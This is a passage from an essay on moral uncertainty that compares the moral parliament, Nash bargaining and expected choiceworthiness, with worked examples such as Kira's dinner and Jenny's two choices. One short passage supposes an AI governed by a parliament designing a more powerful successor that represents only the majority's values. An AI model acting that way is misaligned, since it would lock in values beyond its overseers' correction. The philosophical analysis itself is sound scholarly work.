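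The deal has to be binding, though. If the pleasure delegates broke it and voted for the permanent move while the others kept their word, they would expect 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94 instead of 0.8. The friendship delegates have a similar incentive, and if both sides break the deal, their expected values return to 0.7 and 0.3. Newberry and Ord let delegates form deals but don't specify how they are enforced. *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (2020) addresses this problem for human voters by building the deal into the voting method. One of its two methods automates bargaining over lotteries, and the other lets voters commit to a compromise on condition that enough others do.

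### Kira's Dinner

In Newberry and Ord's main example, Kira's Dinner, Kira's credences give 40 seats to the human view, 30 to the vertebrate view, 10 to the all-animals view and 20 to the ban on pork. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would most plausibly pick the lentil curry, which is also the choice under Maximise Expected Choiceworthiness (MEC). Kira would eat the pork pie under My Favourite Theory (MFT) and the linguine with clams under My Favourite Option (MFO).

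The seats follow from the credences, and each view's permitted meals follow from the description of the case. The rest is Newberry and Ord's judgement, and they acknowledge that the example has too little detail for a formal verdict. They assume that 60 delegates would strongly oppose the pie, that only the 10 all-animals delegates would object as strongly to the linguine, and that nobody would strongly object to the curry. The all-animals delegates would try to talk the others out of the linguine, and everyone else would join them in trying to talk the human-view delegates out of the pie, which leaves the curry.

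This last step is doubtful if dinner is the only motion. The human view ranks the curry last of the three meals, so its delegates would lose by any deal that made the curry certain. The vertebrate view also ranks the linguine above the curry, so a deal about dinner alone could more easily settle on the linguine.

To see how, take the scores invented earlier for MEC, but let the human view score the linguine at 1.5 instead of 1. Suppose that the no-pork delegates, who accept either of the other meals, would vote for the curry if there were no deal. The pie would then have 40 votes and the other meals 30 each. The no-pork delegates offer to switch to the linguine if the human-view delegates do the same, which would give it 90 votes. Every view gains from this in expectation:

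| View | Expected score without a deal | Expected score with the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Vertebrate | −7.7 | 0.9 |
| All animals | −11 | −9 |
| No pork | −20 | 0 |

The curry is more likely to be chosen if the parliament also has other decisions to make. The human-view delegates have little at stake in one dinner, so they might give up their votes on it in return for support in a vote about Kira's next holiday. Newberry and Ord allow such trades, but their example doesn't include anything to trade.

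### The case for the parliament

Newberry and Ord argue that the model avoids the main objections to its rivals. Unlike under MFT, it shouldn't matter whether utilitarianism counts as one theory or as ten versions that agree about the choice, because delegates vote as individuals.

The model also doesn't need an exchange rate between theories. A theory's power depends only on its credence. Its delegates can concentrate that power on the issues they care about most, but they gain nothing by treating every issue as a catastrophe. In the firefighting robot's parliament, deontology would have one seat in a hundred, however large the scores it assigns.

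Newberry and Ord also suggest that someone who tried to follow their own parliament might make better decisions in practice than someone who tried to calculate expected choiceworthiness, even if MEC were the correct standard. Their reason is that people have some idea of how a negotiation between different points of view might go, but few could say how many units of utilitarian value equal a broken promise. Kira's Dinner suggests some caution, since an informal guess about the negotiation can easily skip a step.

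Their argument about compromise uses a diagram with two theories, T1 and T2, as its axes. Option A is excellent on T1 and barely tolerable on T2, and option B is the reverse. Many people would prefer an option that is reasonably good on both. MEC seldom picks such an option, because the options it treats as equally good lie on a straight line, whose slope depends on the credences and the exchange rate.

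Suppose A scores 10 on T1 and 1 on T2, while B scores 1 on T1 and 10 on T2. Option C scores 5 on both, which puts it just below the line from A to B. MEC never picks C, because A and B both average 5.5 with equal weights, and one of them averages more with unequal weights. Option D scores 6 on both, just above the line, and MEC picks it only if the weight on T1 is between about 44% and 56%.

A parliament can pick D more often. Suppose T1 has 70 seats and T2 has 30. Without a deal, the T1 delegates expect 7.3 and the T2 delegates expect 3.7. If 30 delegates from each side switch to D, those figures rise to 7.6 and 4, and D wins by 60 votes to 40. With one-for-one swaps like this, D wins whenever T1 has between 25% and 75% of the seats.

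Option C is harder to reach. The supposed lottery between A and B is always better than C for at least one side, so delegates who care only about expected choiceworthiness would never all agree to C. Newberry and Ord claim only that some versions of the parliament could choose options below the line. Their preferred version could do so only if the delegates disliked gambling to some degree.

### The other rules as parliaments

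Newberry and Ord also use the parliament to compare rules. MFT, MFO and MEC each correspond to a parliament in which nobody bargains or votes tactically. The MEC totals in the table are the scores from the earlier section, summed over 100 delegates.

| Rule | Equivalent parliament | Kira's dinner |
|---|---|---|
| MFT | The largest party decides everything | Pie |
| MFO | Delegates approve every option their theory permits, and the most approvals win | Linguine, with 50 approvals to the pie's 40 and the curry's 30 |
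| MEC | Delegates give every option a score, and the highest total wins | Curry, with 0 to the linguine's −30 and the pie's −1,720 |
| Proportional chances voting | Delegates bargain and then cast one vote each, believing in a lottery | Curry, in Newberry and Ord's judgement |

Under MEC, the method of comparing theories is a rule for how delegates may score options. The rule might require them to score honestly on one common scale, or always to give their worst option 0 and their best 1.

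If every rule is a kind of parliament, then being a parliament is no reason to prefer one rule to another. Newberry and Ord accept that someone might read the equivalence this way, but they think it makes the rules easier to compare and lets philosophers borrow results from political theory. The argument for their own version therefore has to rest on its particular features, the bargaining and the delegates' false belief.

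### What the delegates don't know

The false belief protects minorities only when the delegates have something to bargain over. If Charlie can't visit in the evenings, they have only two options, with no compromise between them. The pleasure account has 70 votes, so Charlie moves in for good, however great the loss on the friendship account. A real lottery would have given him a 30% chance of staying out.

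Greaves, in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, gives the example of someone who is 90% sure that eating meat is permissible and slightly preferable, and 10% sure that it is seriously wrong. MEC would probably recommend refraining. Greaves replaces the voting with a bargaining formula, which recommends eating meat with 90% probability. Under Bostrom's final count, the person always eats meat. In choices like these, the parliament gives the same answer as MFO and likewise ignores the stakes.

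In September 2014 Daniel Dewey, who had earlier proposed the value learner, invited readers of the discussion site LessWrong to help formalise the model. In his post, *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, he borrowed a method from mathematicians who solve problems together by posting many small steps. He started the discussion with two objections that readers had made to Bostrom's original post.

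One objection, from a commenter called Harras, is that the delegates' false belief can make the final count go badly wrong. Suppose most theories agree that it is very important to avoid option X, but each has a slightly different favourite among the alternatives. Their delegates see no need to unite behind one alternative, because they think a vote for any of them reduces X's chance of winning by the same amount. X can then come first with a small share of the votes.

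This undermines the claim that the model doesn't depend on how we count theories. Suppose utilitarianism has 90 delegates in ten groups of nine, and egoism has ten delegates. Each utilitarian group values its own favourite option at 1, the other groups' favourites at 0.99 and the egoist option at 0. If each group votes for its own favourite, it expects 0.09 × 1 + 0.81 × 0.99, or about 0.892. If all ten groups united behind one group's favourite, the other nine would expect slightly less, 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891. They therefore have no reason to unite, and the egoist option wins with ten votes to nine for each utilitarian option, just as egoism won under MFT.

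Kira's parliament has this problem too. If the no-pork delegates vote for the curry and nobody makes a deal, the pie wins with 40 votes, although 60 delegates strongly oppose it. One reply in the 2014 discussion was to allow only votes between two options, or to let delegates approve as many options as they like. Either would reduce vote-splitting but would also change the ballot that was supposed to encourage compromise.

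The false belief can also lead a minority to make a trade that gains it nothing. Suppose the 30 friendship delegates give up all their votes on one motion in return for 15 extra votes on another. They think this gives them a 45% chance of winning the second motion, but if it has only two options, they will lose by 45 votes to 55. Bostrom's utilitarians could likewise bargain hard for the donation to research and still not get it, unless their trades happened to give them a majority.

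Newberry and Ord recognise that members of a real parliament would eventually notice the deception. They reply that the moral parliament is imaginary, so we can stipulate that its members don't know about it. This is reasonable for a person thinking through a decision. Kira can ask what her delegates would agree to if they believed in the lottery, without believing in it herself.

The stipulation is less certain to hold in a program. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) suggests that a powerful AI could simulate a moral parliament to decide how to act, with delegates for views such as utilitarianism, Kantianism and virtue ethics. If the delegates could reason well, they might work out the real rule from past results. In a real lottery, the chance that an option with 60% of the votes wins ten times in a row is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. After seeing ten such wins, a delegate who began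 with a 1% suspicion that the largest share always wins would be about 63% sure of it. Delegates who had learned from human writing might also know the rule already from Bostrom's post.

Wiping the delegates' memories after each vote would hide the pattern, but delegates who trade votes across motions need to remember what others have promised them. A participant in the 2014 discussion proposed delegates with partial amnesia, who would forget earlier votes on an issue but perhaps remember binding agreements.

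The designers could avoid the difficulty by making the delegates very simple. A formula that calculates the best deal as if there were a lottery has no beliefs, so there is no false belief to maintain. But the program would then be a bargaining formula followed by a majority count, and the count would still produce the bad results when there are only two options or the vote is divided. Holding a real lottery would remove the deception and give the friendship account its 30% chance. But an option with one vote in a hundred would then sometimes win, which is why Bostrom and Ord added the count.

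### Threats and other gaps

The other objection Dewey reposted came from Yudkowsky, who pointed out that real negotiators make threats. A delegate might threaten to support a terrible policy unless the others gave way. Yudkowsky also asked whether any form of negotiation corresponds to the right answer about what to do, or is only an awkward way of approximating it.

Bostrom had said that the delegates should not engage in blackmail, but he had not fully specified what that rules out. The supposed lottery makes the problem worse. A lone delegate who votes for a disaster achieves nothing under majority rule, but under proportional chances voting the others believe that this one vote creates a 1% chance of disaster, and they may concede a great deal to prevent it. Newberry and Ord also let delegates add options to a motion, so a delegate could propose a disaster just to threaten to vote for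 it.

A rule against threats has to distinguish them from ordinary offers, which is difficult even in Kira's parliament. The no-pork delegates offered to vote for the linguine if the human-view delegates gave up the pie. They could instead have threatened to vote for the curry unless the human-view delegates did so. The votes are the same either way, so whether it counts as a threat depends on how the no-pork delegates would have voted otherwise. Their theory doesn't settle that, because it permits both the linguine and the curry.

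One participant suggested replacing the delegates' intelligence with a fixed procedure for accepting deals. This would prevent unexpected tactics, but the choice of procedure would largely determine the outcome.

The 2014 discussion found several other gaps:

- **Lopsided choices.** One theory holds that option A is vastly worse than B, while a slightly more probable theory holds that A is a tiny bit better. With nothing else to vote on, the parliament picks A. Participants suggested making the delegates agree on a policy before they know which decisions will arise, or adding dummy motions that the delegates wrongly think are real, so that the theory with more at stake has something to trade. The second idea adds another deception, and whoever wrote the dummy motions would influence how much each theory could buy.
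- **Honesty.** Delegates can gain by exaggerating their preferences. One participant reasoned that everyone would claim to be completely for or against each motion, and would then trade away every vote except those on the issue they cared about most. Another replied that, since the parliament is hypothetical, we can decree that delegates reveal their true preferences. Newberry and Ord later made a similar point.
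- **The order of votes.** If the parliament decides one motion at a time, a delegate who has already received support may have no reason to return it. Voting on everything at once avoids this, but it makes the negotiation harder to work out. Bostrom had also left open who sets the agenda.
- **Theories without suitable numbers.** Bargaining requires delegates to judge how much worse one result is than another. Participants disagreed about how to represent a strict ban on lying. If its delegates never compromise, they take over as soon as they have more than half the seats.
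- **Successors.** An AI whose values come from a parliament might design a more powerful replacement. A majority of its delegates could vote for a replacement that represents only themselves, and the excluded theories would lose their influence permanently. Participants in two workshops in Boston had tried to find a voting system that reliably prevents this, but nothing they tried worked.

One suggestion in the discussion applies the parliament to idealised values by making the delegates simulated versions of a single person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths. The Charlie who reflected piecemeal and the Charlie who weighed everything together would then both have seats. This would remove the need for a single adviser who could compare every life, which Sobel thought impossible. The designers would still have to decide how many seats each path gets.

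The discussion didn't produce an agreed version of the model. Several participants wanted to replace the voting with bargaining theory, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt later did. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (2025), by Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, describes the moral parliament as an early proposal that is still underdeveloped.

### A theory of ideal government

Newberry and Ord raise a broader objection themselves. MEC draws on expected utility theory, which most decision theorists accept, while the moral parliament draws on politics, where no such agreement exists. Real parliaments differ from one another in almost every respect, and every voting method has at least one important theoretical defect. A complete specification of the moral parliament might therefore be about as hard to find as a theory of ideal government.

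They reply that this is a challenge to overcome rather than a decisive objection. Plato compared justice in the state with justice in the soul, and they think he would hardly be surprised if the two problems were equally hard.

The moral parliament avoids some problems of real government, such as corruption and the need to persuade the losing side to obey. Bostrom also argued that people know enough about actual parliaments to make some predictions about the imaginary one, for example that views with more delegates will usually have more influence. But this knowledge comes from parliaments whose members know the voting rules, make threats and sometimes lie. The more of these features Bostrom, Newberry and Ord remove, the less reliable experience of real parliaments becomes as a guide to what the delegates would decide.

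## The parliament as a bargaining problem

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt replace the parliament's votes with bargaining theory, the part of game theory that studies how parties divide the gains from an agreement. They treat the moral theories themselves as the bargainers and calculate the outcome, so nobody has to guess what a delegate might threaten, conceal or find out.

### The formula

Each theory i has a credence p_i and a utility function u_i, which scores every option according to that theory. Options include lotteries between other options, and the scores must reflect how the theory ranks these lotteries. For example, if the pleasure account gives Charlie's evening visits a score of 0.8, it must rank them equal to a lottery with an 80% chance of the permanent move (scored 1) and a 20% chance of staying out (scored 0).

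The calculation also needs a disagreement point, the outcome assumed to follow if the theories reach no agreement. Its score on theory i is d_i, so an option's gain for that theory is u_i(a) − d_i. The solution is the option a that maximises

N(a) = Π_i (u_i(a) − d_i)^p_i

where Π means multiplying over all the theories. Options that any theory ranks below the disagreement point are excluded.

This is the asymmetric Nash bargaining solution. In 1950 John Nash derived the symmetric version, in which every exponent is the same, from four axioms, which Kaczmarek and colleagues list. Rescaling a bargainer's utilities should not change the choice. No available option should be better than the chosen one for one bargainer and at least as good for the rest. Bargainers in identical positions should do equally well. Removing an option that wasn't going to be chosen should not change the choice. Greaves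 adds that the solution is also the equilibrium of several sensible-looking bargaining procedures.

The formula needs no exchange rate between theories, because multiplying a theory's scores by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change the ranking of options. Multiplying all of a theory's scores by 100 multiplies its gains by 100. If the theory has a credence of 0.3, every option's product rises by the same factor, 100^0.3 or about 4. Adding a constant to the scores also adds it to d_i, so the constant cancels out.

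Splitting a theory into identical copies is also harmless, because x^0.2 × x^0.5 = x^0.7. Near-copies cause little trouble. In the earlier parliament with ten slightly different groups of utilitarians, the egoist option won by ten votes to nine. If the disagreement point is each theory's worst score, and egoism is indifferent between the utilitarian options, the Nash solution is a lottery that gives the egoist option a 10% chance and each utilitarian option 9%.

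### Choosing a disagreement point

In a wage negotiation, the disagreement point might be a strike. Nothing corresponds to a strike when the bargainers are theories in one person's head. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest choosing whatever point makes the resulting rule satisfactory, and they discuss three candidates:

- The anti-utopia point gives every theory its worst available score at once, even if no single option would do that.
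- The random dictator point is a lottery in which each theory's favourite option has a chance equal to the theory's credence.
- An external default could be doing nothing, or doing whatever is best apart from morality.

The choice can determine what happens to Charlie. On the pleasure account (credence 0.7), his scores were 1 for the permanent move, 0 for staying out and 0.8 for evening visits. On the friendship account (credence 0.3), they were 0, 1 and 0.9 respectively.

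| Disagreement point | Score for pleasure | Score for friendship | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-utopia | 0 | 0 | Evening visits |
| Random dictator | 0.7 | 0.3 | 68% chance of evening visits, 32% chance of the permanent move |
| Doing nothing (Charlie stays out) | 0 | 1 | Charlie stays out |

At the random dictator point, the pleasure account's expected score is already 0.7. Evening visits would raise it by only 0.1, but would raise the friendship account's score by 0.6. The formula partly corrects this imbalance by adding a chance of the permanent move, which brings the expected scores to about 0.86 for pleasure and 0.62 for friendship.

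Credence affects this result twice, through the disagreement point and through the exponents. If we keep the random dictator point but make the exponents equal, as Kaczmarek and colleagues do in their model, the chance of the permanent move falls to about 8%. But with equal exponents, entering the pleasure account twice would double its bargaining power, which exponents based on credence prevent.

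The random dictator point is also undefined when a theory has two favourites that other theories rank differently. In Kira's dinner, the ban on pork permits the linguine and the curry equally, so someone would have to decide which dish to enter in the lottery for that theory. The anti-utopia point avoids this problem, but a hopeless option such as Abdullah's migraine grant can move it, unless we take each theory's worst score over the undominated options only.

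Doing nothing is the most natural default for a machine, and probably the most dangerous of the three. Charlie stays out because no option is better than the default on the friendship account, which rules out every other option. The account would have the same veto even if our credence in it were one in a million.

In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd objects to choosing a disagreement point because of the verdicts it produces. Lloyd thinks the disagreement point should follow from the idea behind the model, and derives one by giving each theory its own share of the agent's resources. That seems the better method, since a designer who can choose freely between the rows of the table can largely decide what happens to Charlie.

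If Charlie can't visit in the evenings, the first two disagreement points both lead to a 70% chance that he moves in for good. With two options and two opposed theories, the probability of each theory's preferred option equals the credence in that theory, regardless of the stakes.

### A third option that is nearly as good

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a simple case to show the effect of adding a third option. Option A scores 1 on the first theory and 0 on the second, option C scores 0 and 1, and option B scores 0.7 on both. The disagreement point is (0, 0). The bargaining solution is B whenever the credence in the first theory is between 0.3 and 0.7.

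MEC would also choose B throughout that range if we took the scores at face value, because B's average is always 0.7 and A's average equals the credence in the first theory. Outside that range, the two rules give different results. The table shows the results when the credence in the first theory is 0.8.

| Choice | First theory | Second theory | Nash product | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
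| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | **0.80** |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| One third A, two thirds B | 0.8 | 0.47 | **0.72** | 0.73 |

MEC selects A with certainty. The Nash product for A is 0, because A gives the second theory no gain. The product is largest for a lottery with a one-third chance of A and a two-thirds chance of B. If q is the chance of A, the first theory's gain is 0.7 + 0.3q and the second's is 0.7(1 − q). The product is then largest when q = (p − 0.7)/0.3, where p is the credence in the first theory. Even when p is 0.99, q is only about 97%.

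Lotteries are essential because a machine that can only choose A, B or C for certain will pick B however small the credence in the second theory, as long as it isn't zero. Designers may still not want a machine to settle moral questions at random.

### Averaging logarithms

The option with the largest product also has the largest logarithm of that product, which is

log N(a) = Σ_i p_i × log(u_i(a) − d_i)

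The Nash solution therefore maximises a credence-weighted average, as MEC does, but it averages the logarithm of each theory's gain. On a logarithmic scale, going from 1 to 2 counts as much as going from 50 to 100. An extra unit counts for more when a theory has gained little, so the formula favours options in which no theory gains far less than the others.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe this as a form of aversion to moral risk, and argue that it is the wrong form. Suppose two theories are equally credible and the disagreement point is (0, 0). The first act always gives 2 to the first theory and 1 to the second. The second act does the same if a fair coin lands heads, and swaps the scores if it lands tails. If the scores share a unit, MEC ranks the acts equally, since both average 1.5. The Nash product is about 1.41 for the first act and 1.5 for the second, so it favours the second.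 Yet whichever way the coin lands, one theory gets 2 and the other gets 1, so the second act is safer only before the toss.

Their main example is James, who has a fixed sum to give away and is unsure between two moral theories, one favouring a charity for the poor and the other a charity for animals. According to each theory, its favoured charity does far more good than the other, and the last dollar does as much good as the first. Many people in this position want to split the money, but under MEC James should give everything to one charity unless the two tie. If the disagreement point is anti-utopia and his credences are 0.6 and 0.4, the Nash solution splits the money 60:40.

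This supports bargaining less than it seems to, because the formula depends only on expected scores. James would do equally well by the formula if he tossed a weighted coin and gave the whole sum to the poor with a probability of 60% and to animals with a probability of 40%. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with the coin. They consider the defence that if many donors tossed such coins, the total would be divided in about the right proportions. They reply that this solves a coordination problem between donors but doesn't address what one uncertain person should do.

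A tie-breaking rule could make James prefer the actual split, but only when the two options are exactly tied. If the coin flip gave the winning charity one extra dollar, the formula would rank the coin flip above the split.

Greaves points out that people also like to split donations when they are unsure about facts, such as which charity is better run. The Nash formula can't explain that preference, because it applies only to moral doubts. MEC can recommend splitting in both cases if each charity's first dollars do more good than its last. So James's wish to split may reflect a belief about diminishing returns rather than a special attitude to moral risk.

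Lloyd shows that the Nash split is sensitive to a theory's attitude to risk and to the choice of disagreement point. In his example, a donor has a credence of 0.6 in a theory that favours global health and 0.4 in one that favours future generations. The second theory's score is proportional to its share of the budget. The health theory is risk-averse and scores a share h as √h, so 36% of the budget for certain is as good as a 60% chance of all of it (√0.36 = 0.6). A smaller share is therefore acceptable to the health theory, and it gets only about half the money with the random dictator point. With the anti-utopia point it gets 43%. MEC, applied to the same scores, would give it 56%.

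Lloyd sees no reason why a theory should lose money because it is risk-averse. The result makes more sense if √h means that the first dollars spent on health do the most good, since taking away the last dollars then does relatively little harm. A utility function that only records how a theory ranks gambles doesn't distinguish risk aversion from diminishing returns.

### Independence

This preference for lotteries violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory. According to the axiom, if one option is at least as good as another, it remains so when we mix each of them with the same third option in the same proportions. Suppose James has equal credences and we use the anti-utopia point. Giving everything to the poor and giving everything to animals tie, because both have a product of 0. If we mix each option half and half with giving everything to the poor, the first mixture is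 still a certain gift to the poor, with a product of 0. The second is a fair coin toss between the charities, with a product of 0.5. Independence requires the two mixtures to tie as well, but the coin toss has the higher product.

Hänni and Popper (2023), in *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty*, treat this as a failure of rationality. They rely on John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. If the agent and every theory satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and the agent never goes against the theories' unanimous preferences, then the agent must maximise a weighted sum of the theories' utilities. MEC does this, and so does My Favourite Theory, which gives one theory a weight of 1 and the rest 0.

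In any single decision, the Nash solution also maximises some weighted sum, but the weights can change from one decision to the next. Hänni and Popper give an example with two theories, which we can take to be equally credible, and a disagreement point of (0, 0). The first decision is between (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second is between (2, 0) and (0, 1). The Nash solution is to toss a fair coin both times. The coin toss maximises a weighted sum only if the two options tie, which requires equal weights in the first decision but twice as much weight on the second theory as on the first in the second decision.

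Changing weights can be inefficient. If we add up each theory's results, the two coin tosses give expected totals of 1.5 and 1. Letting the second theory decide the first question and the first theory decide the second gives totals of 2 and 1, which is better for one theory and no worse for the other.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't think violating independence is an objection in itself, since any real rival to MEC has to break some axiom of expected utility theory. That is fair, but they still need a reason to prefer the rival, and James's coin is a poor one. The loss across two decisions is more damaging than the violation of independence because it is a problem even for someone who rejects that axiom.

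### When a 1% theory wins

The Nash formula resists fanaticism better than MEC. Under MEC, the firefighting robot went right because deontology, despite a credence of only 0.01, had much larger scores at stake. The left and right rooms scored −1 and −2 on utilitarianism, and −10,000 and −1,000 on deontology. Suppose that without an agreement the robot would rescue nobody, which scores −3 on utilitarianism and −10,000 on deontology. Going left would then gain 2 on utilitarianism and 0 on deontology, while going right would gain 1 and 9,000. Under the Nash solution, the robot goes left with a probability of 98%.

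This good result depends on the disagreement point. Suppose that failing to agree would also kill 99 people out of the robot's sight. The utilitarian score of the disagreement point is then −102, but the deontological score is still −10,000, because it depends here on the person in plain danger. The utilitarian gains become 101 for the left room and 100 for the right, and the robot goes right for certain, as deontology, the 1% theory, recommends.

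Utilitarianism loses because it needs an agreement so badly that its preference between the rooms has become a small part of its gain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the general condition for a choice between two options, where the unlikely theory's favourite wins outright if

p₂/p₁ > (L₁/G₁) × (G₂/L₂)

Here theory 2 is the unlikely one. G₁ and G₂ are the gains to theories 1 and 2 from theory 2's favourite option. L₁ is how much worse that option is than the alternative according to theory 1, and L₂ is how much better it is according to theory 2. In the robot's case, 1/99 is slightly more than (1/100) × (9,000/9,000). They think it is unclear how often this happens in real cases, because that depends on how we choose the disagreement point.

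An unlikely theory can also win through the veto that kept Charlie out of the simulation, or because the designers rule out lotteries. If the robot has to pick one room with certainty, going left has a product of 0 even with the harmless disagreement point, because it gives deontology no gain, so the robot goes right. Kaczmarek and colleagues say that a bargaining approach is unlikely to give a low-credence theory its way when every other theory dislikes the result. For the Nash formula, that is true only if the disagreement point is suitable and lotteries are allowed.

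The protection against large numbers also has a drawback. Because the formula ignores the size of each theory's units, a theory on which almost nothing is at stake has as much influence as one on which disaster is possible. In the extreme case, Greaves notes, the formula gives almost no guidance if the agent has any credence in a theory that values all outcomes equally. No option is a gain by that theory's standards, so every option has a product of 0. Excluding the theory solves this, but it would have to be included again, with its full credence, if it ranked one option even slightly above another.

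### Other bargaining solutions

The best known alternative to the Nash solution is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same proportion of the most it could have gained. It replaces Nash's axiom about removing unchosen options with one about what should happen when better results become available. The reason is that a party's best possible result might reasonably affect what it will settle for, even if nobody expects that result.

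In Charlie's case, with the anti-utopia point, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution mixes the evening visits with a 9% chance of the permanent move, which gives both accounts about 0.82. The standard form of the solution gives this answer whatever the credences are, so it would need some form of weighting to represent moral uncertainty.

Ehud Kalai's proportional solution equalises the gains or fixes their ratio, so it again needs a common unit. Maximising the weighted sum can also count as a bargaining solution, and in this setting it is the same as MEC. Lloyd uses a different rule, Position Maximin, which can include theories that don't follow expected utility theory. The Nash formula has to leave these theories out, and Lloyd thinks they include some plausible forms of deontology.

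Greaves and Cotton-Barratt did not examine these alternatives, so their objections to the Nash solution aren't necessarily objections to bargaining. But some would also apply to the alternatives. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution needs a disagreement point too, and because it depends only on expected scores, it would also treat James's split and his coin alike.

### What people choose for groups

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested whether people prefer the Nash product or the sum. They asked adults in the United States to imagine that a local health department wanted their opinion on three proposals. Each proposal would benefit three groups of equal size by different amounts, for example by shortening their journeys to appointments or adding years to their lives. Participants picked the "best compromise".

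In one scenario, a proposal cut the average cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and by $101 for each of the other two. Another cut it by $51 for all three. The sum of the three groups' savings is larger under the first proposal (203 against 153), but the product is larger under the second (132,651 against 10,201).

In the main set of scenarios, every benefit was 1, 51 or 101. The two rules disagreed in only 162 of the 19,657 possible scenarios, so Moore and colleagues selected 18 of these and presented each in four settings. Some participants saw only the numbers. Others also saw a chart showing the sum as an area, a chart showing the product as a volume, or both. Each condition had 216 answers.

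| | Numbers only | With charts (range over three conditions) |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the product's proposal | 116 of 216 (54%) | 145–165 of 216 (67–76%) |
| Chose the sum's proposal | 37 of 216 (17%) | 24–38 of 216 (11–18%) |
| Chose the shared answer when the rules agreed | 56 of 132 (42%) | 85–100 of 132 (64–76%) |

Someone guessing at random would be right a third of the time. The last row suggests that people who saw only numbers often found the task confusing. But the preference for the product was stronger when charts made the task easier, including the chart designed to illustrate the sum.

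Moore and colleagues also compared the product with a rule that helps the worst-off group most and with a sum with a penalty for inequality. Participants preferred the product to both wherever the rules differed. But at some levels of the penalty, the penalised sum and the product never differed in these scenarios, so we can't tell from this experiment whether people were following something like the Nash product or simply a moderate dislike of inequality.

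The finding is good evidence about how people think benefits should be shared between groups, but much weaker evidence about how to treat moral theories. When a proposal gives a group almost nothing, real people go without, but an option that gives a theory almost nothing treats nobody unfairly unless that theory is true. A defender of MEC can accept every answer in the experiment and still deny that theories have a claim to equal treatment.

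Unlike bargaining between theories, the health scenarios also had a common unit for all the groups' benefits and an obvious starting point, in which nobody benefits. The groups were equal in size, so the scenarios did not test the use of credences as exponents. Nobody had the option of tossing a coin, the case in which the Nash formula seems least intuitive. Moore and colleagues say that the mathematics carries over to one person's competing theories but that the assumptions may not. Their result bears more directly on an AI that has to combine many people's values than on an assistant that is unsure about Charlie's values.

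The choice between the rules may also matter less often than the debate suggests. Moore and colleagues found that the rules led to different choices in only 89 of 12,600 cases from the Moral Machine, a survey about whom self-driving cars should save.

### Two verdicts on the same model

In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that the Nash approach is inferior to at least one version of MEC. That version normalises over the undominated options, so it needs no prior exchange rate either. They think the two approaches deal equally well with hopeless options. The Nash approach is somewhat more resistant to fanaticism, though they are unsure whether this is an advantage. They object that the Nash approach ranks safe compromises and gambles such as James's coin equally, and that its answer can depend on whether decisions are bargained over separately or together.

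The abstract of the paper published in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* in 2024 is more favourable to bargaining. In it, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt present the model as one way of making the parliamentary approach precise, and they call it an open question whether bargaining or the rival version of MEC is better. Their working paper numbered for 2023 still has the earlier abstract, in which they favour MEC.

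Kaczmarek and colleagues cite the published paper for its concerns about randomising and its objection that any choice of which decisions to bundle seems arbitrary. They also quote its new conclusion, that bargaining is not obviously superior to MEC but "neither is it clearly inferior". The draft's two main objections are therefore still there, and the conclusion seems to have changed because they are given different weight.

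The softer verdict is reasonable for James's coin, because people disagree about that case. Lloyd, for example, isn't sure the indifference is implausible. The bundling objection is harder to dismiss, because an assistant that bargained over Charlie's evenings one at a time could reach a different result from one that bargained over the whole year.

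## Which decisions are bargained over together

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate the bundling problem with Jenny, who has two unrelated choices to make. She must either kill one person or let two others die, and she must give $1 million either to local homeless people or to work on reducing the risk of human extinction. She has a credence of 0.5 in total utilitarianism, which slightly favours the killing and strongly favours the extinction work, and 0.5 in a common-sense morality, which strongly opposes the killing and slightly favours giving to the homeless. Each cell lists utilitarianism's score first and common sense's second.

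| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help the homeless | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny applies the Nash formula to each choice separately, she tosses a fair coin each time, because two equally credible theories disagree about which of the two options is better. All four combinations are then equally likely, and the expected score is 0 on both theories. A quarter of the time, Jenny kills someone and gives the money to the homeless, which scores −9 on both.

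If she treats the two choices as one decision with four options, the solution is to let the two die and fund the work on extinction, which scores 9 on both theories. (The disagreement point gives each theory −10, its worst score among the undominated options.) In parliamentary terms, the utilitarian delegates give way on the killing, and in return the common-sense delegates give way on the donation.

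The same option wins whenever Jenny's credence in utilitarianism is between 5% and 95%. At 90%, separate bargaining would give an expected score of 8 on utilitarianism and −8 on common sense, so even utilitarianism scores higher if Jenny considers both choices together.

Decision theorists call a model that leaves out the agent's other choices a small world, and one that includes them all the grand world. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard the grand world as the most fundamental model but think nobody could use it in practice. There is no special reason to treat any one small world as the right one, so they think a usable rule should give the same answer in a wide variety of them. The Nash approach fails this test, which they call small-world consistency.

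A utilitarian can't calculate all the consequences of an act either, but can get a rough estimate of the right answer by considering only the main ones. Jenny's two coins are not a rough estimate of the joint solution, so this problem can't be dismissed on the grounds that few people reject utilitarianism for a similar one.

According to Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, MEC doesn't have this problem as long as every theory treats the issues as separate. That is true if the exchange rate is fixed. If one point on the common-sense scale is worth k utilitarian points, Jenny lets the two die when k is more than 1/19, and funds the work on extinction when k is less than 19. Any k between 1/19 and 19 therefore leads to the good combination, whether or not she considers the choices together.

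However, the version of MEC that they compare with bargaining has no fixed rate, because it normalises over the undominated options. Each of Jenny's separate choices has only two options, so both are ties. If she leaned slightly towards one theory, that theory would decide both choices. The objection applies to this version of MEC too, unless it also normalises over something close to the grand world.

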